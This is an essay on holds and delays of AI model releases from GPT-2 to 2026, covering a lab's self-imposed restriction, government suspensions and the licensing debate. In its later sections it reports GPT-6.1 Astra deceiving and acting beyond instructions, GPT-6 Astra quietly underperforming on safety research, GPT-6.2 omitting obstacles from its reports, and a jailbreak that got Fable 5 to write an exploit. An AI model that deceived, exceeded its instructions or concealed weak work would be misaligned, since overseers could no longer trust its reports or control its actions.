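### GPT-2 and LaMDA

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full one on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

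GPT-2 didn't have to pass any particular test before OpenAI released the full model. During the delay, OpenAI looked for misuse and found no strong evidence of it. It also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but thought even that rate was too low to rely on.

In August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The public therefore got the capability six months after GPT-2 was announced instead of nine, as one would expect when rivals are free to release. No disaster followed, but GPT-2 was so weak by later standards that we can learn little from this about the value of holding back stronger models.

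Google held back a chatbot for longer, and its reasons were closer to stigma. It announced LaMDA in May 2021 but didn't offer the public a general chatbot based on it until Bard in March 2023. In December 2022, when staff asked why OpenAI had released a chatbot first, Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, said that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a startup. But Google feared embarrassment over false or offensive answers, whereas Miller and Tegmark want people to disapprove of the race itself. Google also gave up its caution under competition, opening Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

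### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter of 22 March 2023 asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter proposed that labs and outside experts use the pause to agree on shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed it.

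No major lab paused and no government stepped in. In May Google said it was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and in July Anthropic released Claude 2. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also criticised the letter, so he was not complying with it.

Even so, no company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in the next six months. The first close rivals, Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, came out in early 2024. The other labs needed that long to catch up, so the gap in releases doesn't show that the pause worked. Any claim that a campaign or a law has slowed releases calls for the same caution.

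### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected that the company had no clear legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about it and didn't check users' ages. In April the authority published its conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding a clearer privacy notice, an age check and a form for Europeans who didn't want the company to train on their data.

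Of all the holds, this one was the most like ordinary regulation, because a regulator applied an existing law and told the company what to do. It ended quickly because OpenAI could meet the conditions with notices and forms, without changing the model. Proving that a model won't help hackers would take much longer.

The block was also easy to get around. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools that bypass censorship.

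### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 with no regulator involved. It released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public 63 days later, after spending part of that time building the filters that made a general release possible. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams.

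OpenAI announced its new model on 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while using only about a third as much output. One benchmark can't show that two models are equally dangerous, and OpenAI described its model as better at finding flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. But the result somewhat supports Amodei's view that others would build the same thing "nearly as fast". If Anthropic had held its model back until Christmas, OpenAI would probably have released something similar to the public by July.

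### The executive order of June 2026

The hacking abilities of Mythos Preview also changed US policy. In the following weeks Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a requirement that advanced models be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter article that opposes the idea, reports that the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, subtly walked the comment back. Trump declined to sign a draft order in May, but signed a revised one on 2 June.

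The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about defending computer systems, but one section deals with new models. It tells agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, which the head of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. The draft that Trump rejected allowed up to 90 days of access, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

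In the text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days. If the partners then had exclusive access for two weeks, the total delay would be about six weeks.

Hassett's comparison doesn't fit the order Trump signed, which sets no pass mark and gives no agency the power to refuse a release. The order also includes a disclaimer that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for AI models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the rejected draft contained the same disclaimer.

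*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order still creates part of what a compulsory system would need, a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. That seems right for hacking, but the order includes no similar test for biological weapons or loss of control.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

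On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to direct Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. Because Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone, three days after releasing them.

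The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards). According to Anthropic, the researchers mainly asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same task to weaker models. Several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic obviously wanted this result, but Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. If the executives were right, the US government was denying foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese company.

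Officials may have had a broader worry. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report that the administration had already tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. One official told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay, but it has little to do with the jailbreak, and making Fable 5 safer would not have addressed the concern.

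The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that stopped the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The filter flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users thought the model had become worse. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

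### GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI had planned a general launch. Instead, on 26 June it gave the model to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days later.

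It is hard to tell whether the delay made the model safer. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran additional tests, and Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials. But he didn't describe any of them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

OpenAI's own safety standard doesn't explain the delay either. The company judged that GPT-5.6 had not crossed its "Cyber Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but never assembled a complete attack by itself. The government evidently wanted more caution than OpenAI's standard required.

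### A licence in all but name

A White House official told Axios that companies do not need permission to release their models ("no such permission is required or granted") and that all the testing is voluntary (*Scoop*, 2026).

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, disagrees. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI accepted the government's "request" exactly two weeks after Anthropic had to switch off its best models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches the same conclusion.

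Their description fits June 2026 well. OpenAI held its general launch until officials were satisfied, and Anthropic needed their agreement to bring its models back. It is less clear how well the description fits the months since. The government has not permanently refused any model, and no company is known to have tested whether it can decline a review and release anyway.

The framework would settle some of this, but the administration has kept it secret since finishing it in early August. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. In early November The Information reported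 that the administration was refusing to release any information about the framework.

### Arbitrary power and favouritism

The libertarian Cato Institute objects that nobody knows what made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what later made them safe enough. Without a published standard, a company can't prepare for a review and has no grounds for appeal. Cato also dislikes FDA-style approval, but it considers the informal system worse in some ways, because the FDA has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks and Congress can oversee it.

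This should also worry people who want releases to depend on a safety standard. Developers who face an unpredictable official instead of a clear standard have more reason to seek political favor in Washington and less reason to make their models safer.

Some people also feared favouritism and saw the June order as punishment, because the Defense Department had fallen out with Anthropic months earlier over military use of Claude and was fighting in court to label the company a supply chain risk. The government soon delayed OpenAI's model too, which counts against this view. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after customers had started using its models, and the order took effect immediately. The government might have treated Anthropic differently because it had refused to pause when officials first asked, not because of a grudge. Outsiders can't tell,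 because the government gave no detailed reasons.

Several other conflicts of interest are possible. Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic but also sells rival models. OpenAI reportedly offered the US government a 5% stake, though Altman has disputed the accuracy of those reports. If the government owned part of one developer, it would profit from delaying the others. Conner also imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats.

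Exam boards publish the pass mark but hide the questions, and a hacking test could be handled the same way. There is a good reason to hide the questions, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass the test. But keeping the whole test secret also hides the details from many of the people who have to comply. The forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most lab employees have no security clearance.

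Some critics want to avoid compulsory review. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, expects any regulatory choke point to become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have let the government test models before release since 2024, and cites a suggestion by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that labs share significantly more capable models with CAISI a few weeks before launch. This would need no new law, but it would give the government no recourse if a company listened to its concerns and released the model anyway.

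Other critics want Congress to limit the power that the administration has already used. Conner would let a president temporarily restrict a model if the government disclosed the decision and the company could challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to overrule it. Cato also wants a law, but a much narrower one that covers only significant risks. In its statement on the June order, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The strongest objections to what happened in June are therefore that the government acted without rules, and they are compatible with requiring models to meet published standards before release.

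A law would also give this power a firmer legal basis. Just Security, a legal website, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit system without authority from Congress. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds that export-control rules are also a poor fit for the June order. The department that issued the order had previously said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The Trump administration had also cancelled a rule that would have added model weights to the list of controlled items.

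A company might therefore win in court, but it would probably lose more by suing than by negotiating. A lawsuit can take months, while Anthropic got its models back in 19 days by negotiating. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to want the dispute over quickly.

### Is a model speech?

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that official approval of AI models looks like prior restraint, in which a government blocks publication instead of punishing people afterwards if what they publish breaks the law. American courts almost never allow it. People use chatbots to write news, fiction and political argument, so a government that can block a chatbot may be able to influence what they write.

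The closest precedent is a 1990s encryption case, in which the US government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled two to one that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because it gave officials so much discretion. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling isn't binding.

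Model weights are less obviously speech than source code, because programmers read each other's code to learn how it works, but nobody can read billions of learned numbers that way. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unsettled whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

The 1965 film censorship case *Freedman v. Maryland* suggests what those protections might be. The Supreme Court allowed states to review films before cinemas showed them, but only if the censor acted quickly, went to court to stop a film and proved that the law did not protect it. An AI regulator could easily accept a deadline and a prompt hearing. The burden of proof would be harder to accept, because supporters of pre-release approval want the developer to prove that a model is safe. If courts treated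 models like films, the government might have to prove that a model was dangerous, which would make it much easier to release one when the evidence was unclear.

The objection is stronger against private negotiations than against a narrow test, because an official who measures whether a model can break into a computer has little reason to ask about its politics. Conner imagines an administration secretly demanding changes to what a model says before allowing its release, and Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI". There is no evidence of such demands over GPT-5.6, but the public doesn't know what OpenAI's "many changes" were.

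### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The next hold was a company's own decision. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This was the only hold of 2026 prompted by a model's own behavior rather than by what people might do with it.

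When OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers already had a recent alternative. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two smaller models the week before the cancellation (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers got their next flagship two to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out.

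The replacement was not clearly better behaved than the model already on sale. In its announcement of GPT-6.2, OpenAI reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI may in effect have required its new model to be about as safe as the old one. Such a standard stops models from getting worse but allows any faults the last one had. OpenAI had reported earlier in November that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without admitting it.

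OpenAI may have lost its lead by waiting. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Anthropic's model.

Cancelling a release doesn't stop a company from using a model internally. Jain at least recognised this problem, saying OpenAI wanted its development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it".

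### The delays compared

| Model | Held back | Length | Who decided | Reason or standard | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (full version) | 14 February to 5 November 2019 | 264 days | OpenAI | Fear of fake news and spam | Misuse studies, a detector |
| LaMDA | May 2021 to March 2023 | About 22 months | Google | Reputation, unreliable answers | Google built Bard |
| Anything beyond GPT-4 | Pause requested March 2023 | None | No lab complied | Proposed shared safety rules | Nothing |
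| ChatGPT in Italy | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | 28 days | Data protection authority | Privacy law, published conditions | Notices, opt-out form, age check |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April to 9 June 2026 | 63 days, until Fable 5 | Anthropic | Its own view of the hacking risk | Filters for general users |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | 19 days | Commerce Department | No published standard | A new filter |
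| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July 2026 | 13 days | OpenAI, at the government's request | No published standard | Unnamed changes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled September 2026 | Successor 2–7 weeks after planned date | OpenAI | Its own alignment bar | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra |

The public eventually got every one of these systems or a successor at least as capable, which fits the inevitability argument. But the argument is wrong about particular release dates, which companies and officials moved by between two weeks and almost two years.

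The two longest delays in the table came when there was less competition, and in both cases other developers had already released something similar by the time the delay ended. None of the later holds in the table lasted more than ten weeks. OpenAI took longer to release two other models it announced in 2024. Its reasoning model o3 took almost four months and its video generator Sora took almost ten. OpenAI used part of each wait for safety testing, but probably also needed time to finish the products. So there is little evidence on whether developers would keep to a six-month gate under pressure from rivals.

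The events of June 2026 show that one government can hold back two leading American developers at once. For five days, from 26 June to 1 July, neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 was available to the general public. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that such limits could hand Chinese companies a victory. If Chinese developers are months behind, a delay of two or three weeks is too short to do that, though foreign customers might still switch to a supplier whose models Washington can't block.

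None of the eight cases involved the kind of safety standard that Tegmark or *Certified Safe* proposes, which a model must meet before release. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a model that failed a safety standard, but OpenAI set the standard and judged the result. The government's two holds involved safety tests without a published pass mark. Only Italy's regulator published the conditions that a company had to meet, and those concerned privacy.

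Stigma played no visible part in the government's decisions, which were about hacking. Protesters have stopped data centres, but no hold on a model followed a protest. If public disapproval influenced any of the holds in 2026, it was probably the one on GPT-6.1 Astra. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that Altman and Amodei had joined other industry leaders earlier that month in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures. Altman would have looked foolish releasing a deceptive model a few weeks later. But the test results are enough to explain the hold, and OpenAI was ready to release another flagship within two months.
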